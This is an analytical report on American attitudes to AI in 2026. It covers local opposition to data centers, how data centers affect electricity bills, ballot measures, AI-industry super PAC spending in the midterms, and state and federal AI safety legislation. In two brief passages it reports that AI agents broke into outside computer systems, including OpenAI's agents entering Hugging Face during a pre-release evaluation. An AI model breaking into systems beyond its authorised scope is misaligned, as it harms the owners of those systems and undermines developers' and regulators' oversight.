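Chatbot use grew from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited stayed about the same, so opinion won't necessarily improve as more people try the products. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users and the most likely to expect harm to society. These views are compatible because the benefit goes to the user, while much of the harm people fear would fall on others. A student can find ChatGPT helpful for an essay and still think that a generation of students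 who use it will learn less.

The third reply is that stopping AI would deprive the public of its benefits. Altman has written that with enough computing power AI might cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that a shortage would force people to choose between such goals. This is a serious argument against a permanent halt, but most Americans don't seem to want one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that they want to slow development rather than stop it, and that they are optimistic about AI's scientific advances. Slowing down would still hurt some patients if it delayed a cure by two years. But in the Associated Press poll, only about half of adults considered it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China, while eight in ten wanted human control.

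Experts are far more hopeful than the public about AI's long-term effect on jobs. In Stanford University figures cited by The New Republic, 73% of AI experts were positive about it, compared with 23% of the public. The experts know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it. Their optimism won't reassure people who doubt that the companies will share the benefits or handle the dangers well. In a July 2026 YouGov poll, fewer than one in five Americans trusted technology companies to manage the development of AI.

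## Why data centers became the main target

Data centers give Americans who distrust AI companies some of the leverage they otherwise lack. The public has no vote on which model OpenAI trains next, but a company needs permission to build a data center. A local board usually has to approve the land use, a utility has to connect the building to the grid, and a state agency may have to license its generators. Residents can speak at the hearings and vote out officials who ignore them.

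Data centers are also hard to overlook. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) describes Project Jarvis, a proposal to put 60-foot buildings on old farmland near Port St. Lucie, Florida. The site would have used up to 1 gigawatt (GW) of electricity, enough for a mid-size city, and brought in up to $13.5 billion in investment. The developers promised to build their own water facilities and to set the buildings back so that drivers wouldn't see them. They still lost a key planning vote in October 2025, and they withdrew in February 2026 after the governor proposed AI regulation.

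Few residents can expect to work in a data center. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that a typical data center employs about 50 people full time. Construction can employ about 1,500 at its peak but lasts only a year or two. Developers also often negotiate under code names and confidentiality agreements, so residents may hear about a project late and not know which company will use it.

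A national complaint about AI can therefore turn into a local one about a particular site, but residents also have local reasons to object. Water came up in over 40% of the contested projects that Heatmap's research service reviewed, followed by energy use, electricity prices and noise, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reported that by November 2026, electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction were among the main concerns of people voting on data centers.

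### How a data center changes other people's bills

Regulators let a utility charge its customers enough to cover its costs and earn a return on the plants and lines it has built. They divide that amount among groups of customers, often by how much each group uses when demand peaks. A very large new customer changes both the total and each group's share.

Suppose a utility has a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts (MW), half of it from 250,000 households. Its plants and lines cost $600 million a year. The households pay half of that, or $100 a month each. A company then asks the utility for 250 MW to run a data center. The numbers are illustrative and leave out fuel, which each customer pays for separately.

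| What happens | Yearly cost of plants and lines | Households' share | Monthly cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $600 million | 50% | $100 |
| The grid has room, and connecting the data center costs $25 million a year | $625 million | 40% | $83 |
| The utility needs new plants and lines for $250 million a year | $850 million | 40% | $113 |
| The utility needs the same equipment, but the data center pays for all of it | $850 million | 35% | $100 |
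| The utility builds the equipment, but the data center never opens | $850 million | 50% | $142 |

If everyone pays in proportion to peak demand, other customers' bills rise when

*c* / *d* > *C* / *D*

where *C* and *D* are the existing cost and demand, and *c* and *d* are what the data center adds. In the example, existing customers pay $0.6 million per megawatt, so bills fall if the new equipment costs less than $150 million a year and rise if it costs more. New plants and lines usually cost more than old ones, which customers have already partly paid off. Bills therefore tend to fall while the grid has room and rise once it runs out.

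A data center can also raise bills far away. In much of the country, utilities buy power in regional markets, where a shortage raises the price of power from old plants as well as new ones. The largest market, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and Illinois. It holds auctions to set how much power plants are paid to be available when demand peaks. The price of this capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. If the utility in the example bought all its capacity in that market, the increase would cost each household about $15 a month, even if the new data centers were in another state.

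### What has happened to actual bills

PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of that second auction. PJM serves about 67 million people, so this is roughly $139 per person for the year, although businesses pay part of it. The estimate compares the actual auction with a hypothetical one without data centers. Plant closures and changes in the auction's rules also pushed the price up. Still, it is the strongest evidence that data centers have already raised bills. Prices in the next two auctions reached a cap.

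Nationwide data from before the squeeze show the opposite pattern. Wiser and colleagues (2025), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that from 2019 to 2024 average electricity prices rose less in states where demand grew more. A 10% increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, against a national average of around 13 cents. In North Dakota, where demand grew especially fast, inflation-adjusted prices fell. This is probably because more customers shared the cost of the same lines. But cheap electricity also attracts large customers, so low prices may explain some of the growth in demand. Most of the largest AI data centers also opened after the study period or have yet to open.

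JLARC's study of Virginia found that data centers had so far been paying the cost of serving them. But it also found that if their growth continued without limits, a typical household served by Dominion Energy could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation, for power plants and transmission lines. In another forecast, reported by Fortune (2026) in June, wholesale electricity costs rise by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover local wires, repairs and billing.

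Contract terms can affect how much other customers pay for data centers. In Indiana, the utility NIPSCO expects a deal with Amazon to return about $1 billion to its other customers over 15 years. NIPSCO gains from the deal, but its forecast suggests that a data center can pay more than its own costs. In Ohio, regulators decided in 2025 that new data centers served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Such rules protect households from paying for a data center that never opens. Requests for connections then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many of them had been speculative.

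The fear of higher bills is therefore well founded in regions that are short of power, and less so where the grid has spare capacity. The 21 ballot measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois, out of 41 nationwide in November 2026, fit this pattern, since PJM covers Ohio and part of Illinois. But Ohio also has more than 200 data centers and many towns where residents can put a question on the ballot, which could explain its high number of measures.

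### Water, noise, land and tax breaks

Most of Virginia's data centers use no more water than a large office building, according to JLARC, but a few use far more. Closed-loop cooling reduces water use by recirculating it. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) notes critics' response that even efficient systems can strain local supplies at the largest sites. For a town with one well, the amount a project would take from the local supply in a dry summer matters more than the national total.

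The noise comes mainly from cooling equipment and generators. JLARC found that it rarely reaches levels that damage hearing but can bother neighbors because it never stops. Better zoning can solve much of this by keeping data centers away from homes. The loss of rural land is harder to fix, because a quieter building will not satisfy residents who want a place to stay rural. Local air pollution is an older complaint. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting data centers for years before the November votes.

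Tax breaks connect the local dispute to the complaint about inequality. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural residents saw "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centers. But data centers can also pay a lot of property tax. In Virginia localities with an established data center industry, they provided up to 31% of local revenue. A project can therefore lose money for the state while raising money for the county, or the reverse.

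### How the trackers count opposition

Newspapers most often quote figures from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, and Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap. Data Center Watch counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro counts only projects that developers or governments canceled after sustained opposition. It draws on public records, press reports and a continuous survey of officials.

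| Period | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | Heatmap: canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | 6 projects |
| 2025 | 48 projects, $156 billion | 25 projects, 4.7 GW |
| January to March 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion | 20 projects, $41.7 billion, 3.5 GW |
| April to June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | |
| July to September 2026 | | About $130 billion |

Fortune (2026) reported Data Center Watch's total for 2025 in May, and Gizmodo (2026) reported Heatmap's. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) called the surge in early 2026 "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". Data Center Watch's count fell by 40% the next quarter, to 45 projects, which was still nearly as many as in all of 2025. Those 45 made up more than half of the large projects it began tracking that quarter. It had also found 843 opposition groups across every state except Hawaii.

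Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found that half of that sum came in the third quarter, and that about half of the projects that met a local backlash during the year had been canceled. The tracker Relae counted 16 cancellations in the same quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Those 16 projects were worth $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for the quarter. Local governments stopped 11 of them, seven by denying them and four by banning data centers through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

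Dollar totals are a poor measure of opposition. They come from developers' own announcements, which can be optimistic, and a few huge projects can dominate them. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment. But some withdrawals may be attributed to opposition when the developer couldn't find a tenant or enough power. Cancellations would also have risen somewhat because companies proposed more data centers. Both Data Center Watch and Heatmap sell research on these risks, so they benefit if the risks seem important. However, the sharp rise since 2024 appears in every count and is too large for definitions alone to explain.

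### From local bans to a national proposal

Most restrictions are local. The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* put the number above 300 by June 2026. New Orleans has adopted a moratorium, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). In September, Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications even though it depends on the industry's taxes. Some places now act before anyone has proposed a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

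States followed. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium in the spring of 2026, but the governor vetoed it. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose one. For up to a year, her order stops new data centers that need more than 50 MW while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). More than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were waiting for grid connections in the state.

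Texas matters more because developers want to build so much there. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the state's main grid and said none could proceed until the audit was finished. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists what developers must disclose, including who owns the project, what subsidies it gets, and where its water and power will come from. In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

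KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) found that the Texas pause could delay about 300 large data centers, far fewer than the 1,800 cited in some national coverage, and that it did not cover many others. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported that regulators were reviewing environmental permits again by November 18, after Abbott had lost his bid for re-election. The grid operator had aimed to finish its audit by December.

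In March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passed protections for safety, workers, the environment and electricity customers. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would use the halt in construction as leverage to regulate AI itself, a broader goal than that of a town that wants quieter fans or lower bills. After the midterm elections, several leading House Democrats also called for a national moratorium.

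The White House tried to deal with electricity bills without stopping construction. Also in March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to supply or buy the new power their data centers need and to cover the cost of grid upgrades, even if they don't use the electricity. In the example above, this would keep households at $100 a month instead of $113 or $142. But the pledge is voluntary, and state regulators, not the White House, set most retail rates. A company can also keep the pledge and raise market prices if its data center opens before the new power plant does. Abbott took a similar approach with more authority in June, when he told Texas regulators to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they cause (Texas Scorecard, *Abbott Directs Regulators To Make Data Centers Pay Their Own Infrastructure Costs*).

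Such promises did not win over voters on November 3, when the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that in Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, while Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned all data centers.

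These towns are not representative of the country, because a measure typically reaches the ballot where a project or a campaign has already angered people. Some of the measures were also advisory questions with no legal force, though Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists other kinds, from zoning referendums to rules that require a public vote on future projects. But even in angry towns, data center opponents would still be expected to lose a few of these votes, and in a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

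Voting against a data center doesn't always stop it. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center for OpenAI and Oracle began weeks after the community had voted against it, because the developer sued and the township settled. Developers have challenged other local bans in court and have begun to win, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. A small town may decide to negotiate if the company can spend more on lawyers than the town's entire budget.

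### What lost sites mean for frontier development

Heatmap compares the $260 billion in canceled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies are expected to invest in 2026. Capacity is a better basis for comparison because developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years. Dividing it by one year's investment gives about a third, which overstates the share lost.

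| | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Projects canceled in 2025 | 4.7 GW |
| Projects canceled in January to March 2026 | 3.5 GW |
| Under construction nationwide, early to mid-2026 | About 32 GW |
| Texas projects the audit could delay | 49.8 GW |
| Forecast US data center demand in 2035 | 106 GW |
| Requests to connect to the main Texas grid | 474 GW |

The 32 GW total is a rough figure inferred from Leodex's *Texas ends data center subsidies, demands grid infrastructure funding*, which puts Texas's share at 6.5 GW, or about a fifth. BloombergNEF, a research firm, produced the 2035 forecast and the estimate of the Texas delay, as Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. Heatmap has not given a capacity for all of 2026, but at Project Jarvis's cost of $13.5 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would correspond to about 19 GW.

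Developers may not have planned to build all of that capacity. Data centers account for about 90% of the Texas connection requests, or 427 GW, which is four times the 2035 forecast for the whole country. Most of those projects will never be built, even without opposition. Developers often request connections in several places and build in only one, so losing a site can cost them much less than its announced value.

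Other shortages already hold construction back. In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could be delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). About 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction, and a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline blamed limited power, a shortage of grid equipment, and opposition. A one-year moratorium might not delay a project that would have waited two years for a transformer anyway.

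Because of the construction time, the cancellations in 2026 also can't have slowed that year's models, which developers train in buildings that got their permits years earlier. Any effect should appear from about late 2027, when the canceled projects would have begun to open.

Its size depends on how fast compute is growing. Suppose a developer's compute triples every year and lost sites leave it with a fraction *x* less than it would otherwise have had. It then reaches each level of compute later by

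12 × ln(1 / (1 − *x*)) / ln 3 months

A 10% loss would delay it by about five weeks, and a 30% loss by about four months. These figures are illustrative, and the delays would grow if cancellations accumulated from year to year. The effect on the most capable models could be even smaller, because a developer short of compute can limit free users' access before it cuts research.

Developers can also get around opposition, most simply by building somewhere else, since training doesn't need to happen near users. This becomes harder as more places adopt bans before anyone asks to build, but one willing county with enough power can host several gigawatts of data centers. Companies can also build abroad, as many opponents of moratoriums predict, but they would then depend on foreign governments and American chip export rules.

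On-site power lets developers avoid the wait for a grid connection and part of the dispute over electricity bills, but it creates another dispute when the power comes from gas. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines before it had permits for them, and neighbors and civil rights groups objected to the pollution. The data center opened unusually fast, so the approach can work for developers even when it angers people nearby.

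The extra cost of on-site power is also small compared with the cost of the chips. A 1 GW data center running all year uses 8.8 million megawatt-hours. If on-site power costs $40 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the owner pays an extra $350 million a year. If the building and its chips cost $40 billion and last five years, they cost $8 billion a year, and on-site power adds about 4% to that. A developer that wants to be early will readily pay this, just as Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute.

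### Who benefits from a shortage

Local bans mostly stop new data centers, and the resulting shortage of sites makes existing ones more valuable. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own many data centers and can get more compute from the same grid connection by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. SpaceX gains as a landlord, since Anthropic and Google already rent from it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved far more compute than a new competitor could, but much of it depends on data centers that haven't been built yet. A contract with a cloud provider doesn't help if the provider can't get a permit, and in a shortage the provider may use its compute for its own models first, a risk that Anthropic disclosed to its investors. Smaller developers that have neither buildings nor long contracts are in the worst position, because they would have to bid for whatever is left.

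Opposition to data centers therefore probably strengthens the largest companies relative to the rest, the reverse of what many opponents want. It may not make the remaining companies more careful either, since in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limits on compute can lead companies to cut safety. A national moratorium would slow the leaders much more than local bans do, because they couldn't move to the next county. Even then, a year or more of construction already under way could continue unless the law stopped that too.

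## How the backlash affected elections and law

A national moratorium and most national rules on how developers test and release their models would need an act of Congress. The 2026 midterm elections decided who would vote on such laws. People in the AI industry spent heavily on those elections, some to prevent regulation and some to promote it.

### Two networks of super PACs

The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It spends through one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans,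 American Mission. It also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

Public First, founded a few months later to counter Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. It also has an arm for each party. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money go to elections. The condition has limited effect because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other costs and ask its other donors to pay for campaigns. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

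The AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. This was about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on congressional races, a total from Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's political giving at more than $180 million, but that figure includes money the groups had not spent and gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors. Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reported in August that super PACs on both sides also spent on state elections.

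The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, was one of the candidates. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about two-fifths of it on ads for or against Bores. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept a critic out of Congress but did not get an ally elected. The defeat may still discourage other state legislators, few of whom could easily withstand an $8 million campaign against them.

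The table shows this primary and four of the closer general elections in which the networks spent money.

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and a pro-data center super PAC: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
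| Florida's 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana's 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

In the general elections, a candidate's party mattered more than which network paid for the ads. Three of the four Republicans lost, including one supported by the pro-safeguards network. In Florida, a Democrat supported by the network that opposes strict rules won. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

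*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But most of the super PACs' money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $64 million in Ohio alone, so the count is weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

The networks had mostly avoided close races by then. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. This money can't have changed who sits in Congress, but it may have bought goodwill. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes crypto super PACs using the same approach to reward loyal politicians and improve their win rates.

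AI money had also become a political target. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, an ad criticized the Republican Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC, and she lost by about three points. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans, for a total of at least 54 of 100, and won about 255 of the 435 House seats by an Associated Press estimate (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). Democratic candidates who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher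 regulations ahead*, 2026).

Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after promising to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. Governor Greg Abbott lost in Texas even though he had ordered his audit of data centers three months before the vote.

Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had promoted a $20 billion Amazon project in June 2025. By August 2026, a poll had found that nearly three-quarters of the state's voters did not want a data center near them, and Shapiro had announced what he called the strictest rules in the nation. His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, went further and proposed a statewide moratorium (Garekar, 2026, *A tech issue driving voter anger in US battleground states*). Shapiro won. Garrity's defeat, like Abbott's, suggests that opposing data centers was not enough to win an election.

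### Anger at AI, anger at Trump, or neither

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) give this some support. Data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, and most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans did not want one in their community. Most opponents would therefore have voted Democratic even if data centers had changed no votes.

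Another exit poll, released by the advocacy group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). A party winning by a wide margin tends to lead on most issues, so the result doesn't show that the data center issue influenced voters.

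Campaign ads are less direct evidence but harder to dismiss. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads on AI or the power of technology companies in 136 federal and governors' races, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the largest technology companies, argues that candidates test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them. But consultants can be wrong or copy each other. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that operatives from both parties said before the vote that the message was performing poorly, and that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't.

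Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks voters were punishing President Trump. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him warning against confusing "an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate". He pointed out that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data center bans won more often than those who supported them. His group began with money from Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, but the size of the Democratic victory supports his view, since Trump was unpopular on nearly every issue. The comparison of candidates is weaker evidence, because those who supported bans may have run in harder states.

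Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. Similarly, 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll called AI data centers the country's most important issue. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, voters named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

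These polls conflict less than they seem to, because a question about the most important issue allows only one answer, while a voter can name several major factors. Someone who blames a data center for a high electricity bill may also answer "the cost of living". The most likely explanation for the Democratic victory is mainly Trump and high prices, with anger at AI adding a little in some places. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign would have been a better test, because it would have shown whether those who turned against AI also changed their vote.

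### How a minor issue can change policy

An issue that decides few votes can still change what both parties promise. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district, and 3,000 of them choose a candidate based only on AI policy, with four in five of those wanting tighter rules. If only one candidate promises such rules, that candidate gets 2,400 of these votes and the opponent gets 600. That gap is 1.8 percentage points of the total vote, enough to decide a close race.

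The opponent therefore has good reason to make the same promise. Once both have made it, the 3,000 voters have no reason to prefer either candidate, and AI stops affecting who wins, but the winner has promised tighter rules. This is roughly what happened in Pennsylvania, where the Democrats' opponents had also turned against data centers. *Reason* suggests that this explains why ads about data centers did so little for Democrats.

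The same low priority makes it easier for lobbyists to shape bills. Few voters who want a crackdown will read a bill closely enough to tell whether it would achieve one, but the companies it affects will. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, told a Newsweek panel that some industry leaders ask for regulation but want very little of it, according to Mills. Public anger can force a legislature to take up AI, but it has much less influence on the details that determine whether a law slows companies down.

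### The law at the end of 2026

The binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and describe the risks of a new model when they release it. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban away before signing the bill in December 2025.

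In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, under which the state will certify independent evaluators of AI models and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The Trump administration has tried to limit such laws. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so in a December 2025 order Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened some of their federal grants, and asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress to pass. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for that law, asking Congress to override burdensome state laws, bar states from regulating how developers build models, and avoid creating a new AI regulator. The December order exempted state data center rules from the proposed preemption, so towns could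 probably keep most of their bans even if Congress did everything Trump asked.

Congress considered several safety bills in September, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems:

- **An emergency shutdown:** Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought quick passage of his AI Emergency Button Act, and the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).
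- **A ban on superintelligence:** Bernie Sanders proposed one, but senators did not expect his bill, Kennedy's or Hawley's to move (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).
- **A bipartisan safety bill:** Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on theirs, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
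- **A negotiated compromise:** A Senate draft would have given developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, in return for overriding state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
- **Mandatory review:** On September 29, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

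A single senator can block a unanimous consent request, so Cruz's objection does not show that a majority opposed mandatory review. Because he objected, the Senate left for the election without a recorded vote. On the same day, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

Democrats will not be able to pass a safety law alone when the new Congress meets in January 2027. With 54 senators, they need six Republicans to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block most bills. To override a veto, they would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 13 Republicans in the Senate and about 35 in the House. Trump wrote in September that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He would probably sign a safety law only if it also gave him something he wanted.

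Democrats can now block a bill that overrides state AI laws without replacing them, and Republicans can block a federal safety law that leaves state laws in place. The obvious compromise is to offer preemption of state laws in exchange for federal safety rules, as the Senate draft tried to do, and the election has strengthened the Democrats' bargaining position. Until the two parties agree, new binding rules will have to come from the states, or from courts in cases such as Florida's against OpenAI.

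### How each kind of law changes the reward for speed

The game with two companies shows how these laws would affect a developer's choice. The table lists a company's expected payoff under several laws when its rival is cautious, again with illustrative numbers.

| Law | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60.2 |
| Disclosure, with small fines | 48 | 60.2 |
| A review that takes away most of the fast company's head start, so that it wins 55% of the time instead of 70% | 48 | 47.3 |
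| A review with a 25% chance of keeping the fast company's model off the market | 48 | 45.2 |
| Liability that costs each company 130 in a catastrophe | 42.8 | 42.0 |

In the last three rows, caution is also the better choice against a fast rival.

Disclosure rules hardly change companies' payoffs directly. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But disclosure can help companies pace themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies facing a medium level of danger can do so only if each soon learns how far the other has got, and published reports help them learn this sooner. Under SB 53, however, developers send their reports on risky internal use of models to a state office, where rivals can't see them. The law also penalizes developers for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives them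 a reason to promise less.

Protection for employees may turn out to be the most useful part of a disclosure law. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing, to keep releases on schedule. A regulator would have trouble learning this from a company's published framework.

Testing before release changes the payoffs more, because every competitor has to wait for the same review and nobody gains on the others. In the game, a review that can block a model works once a fast company has more than about a 20% chance of failing it, provided that failing puts the company out of the race. The power to block matters much more than any fine. A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have fined developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an untested model. That minimum would have been about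 half a percent of Anthropic's revenue.

However, a test before release can miss serious harm that a model does during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a pre-release evaluation. If developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones, a model may be most dangerous while it is still inside the company. To cover that period, a review would have to begin during development. This would be more intrusive and require many more qualified inspectors than the government now has.

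Liability makes a disaster more expensive for the company that causes it and lets the company decide how to avoid one, but no company could pay for the worst disasters. On the panel that Mills describes, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with an existential risk. A duty of care like the one in the Senate draft would make it easier to sue a careless developer, but it would not increase the amount the developer could pay. Florida has instead asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Such an order would take effect before any harm occurs, but it would not bind OpenAI's rivals.

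Preemption has no row in the table because its effect depends on what replaces the state laws. If nothing does, developers would be only slightly less restrained, since today's state laws barely change the payoffs. Preemption would matter more by blocking laws that states have not yet passed, such as a ban on risky releases like the one New York dropped. If Congress replaced the state laws with a strong national review, the reward for speed would fall everywhere at once. Developers also reasonably complain about having to follow many different sets of rules, which is hardest on small companies. A single standard, strict or lax, would solve that problem.

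### Whether voters are asking for the right laws

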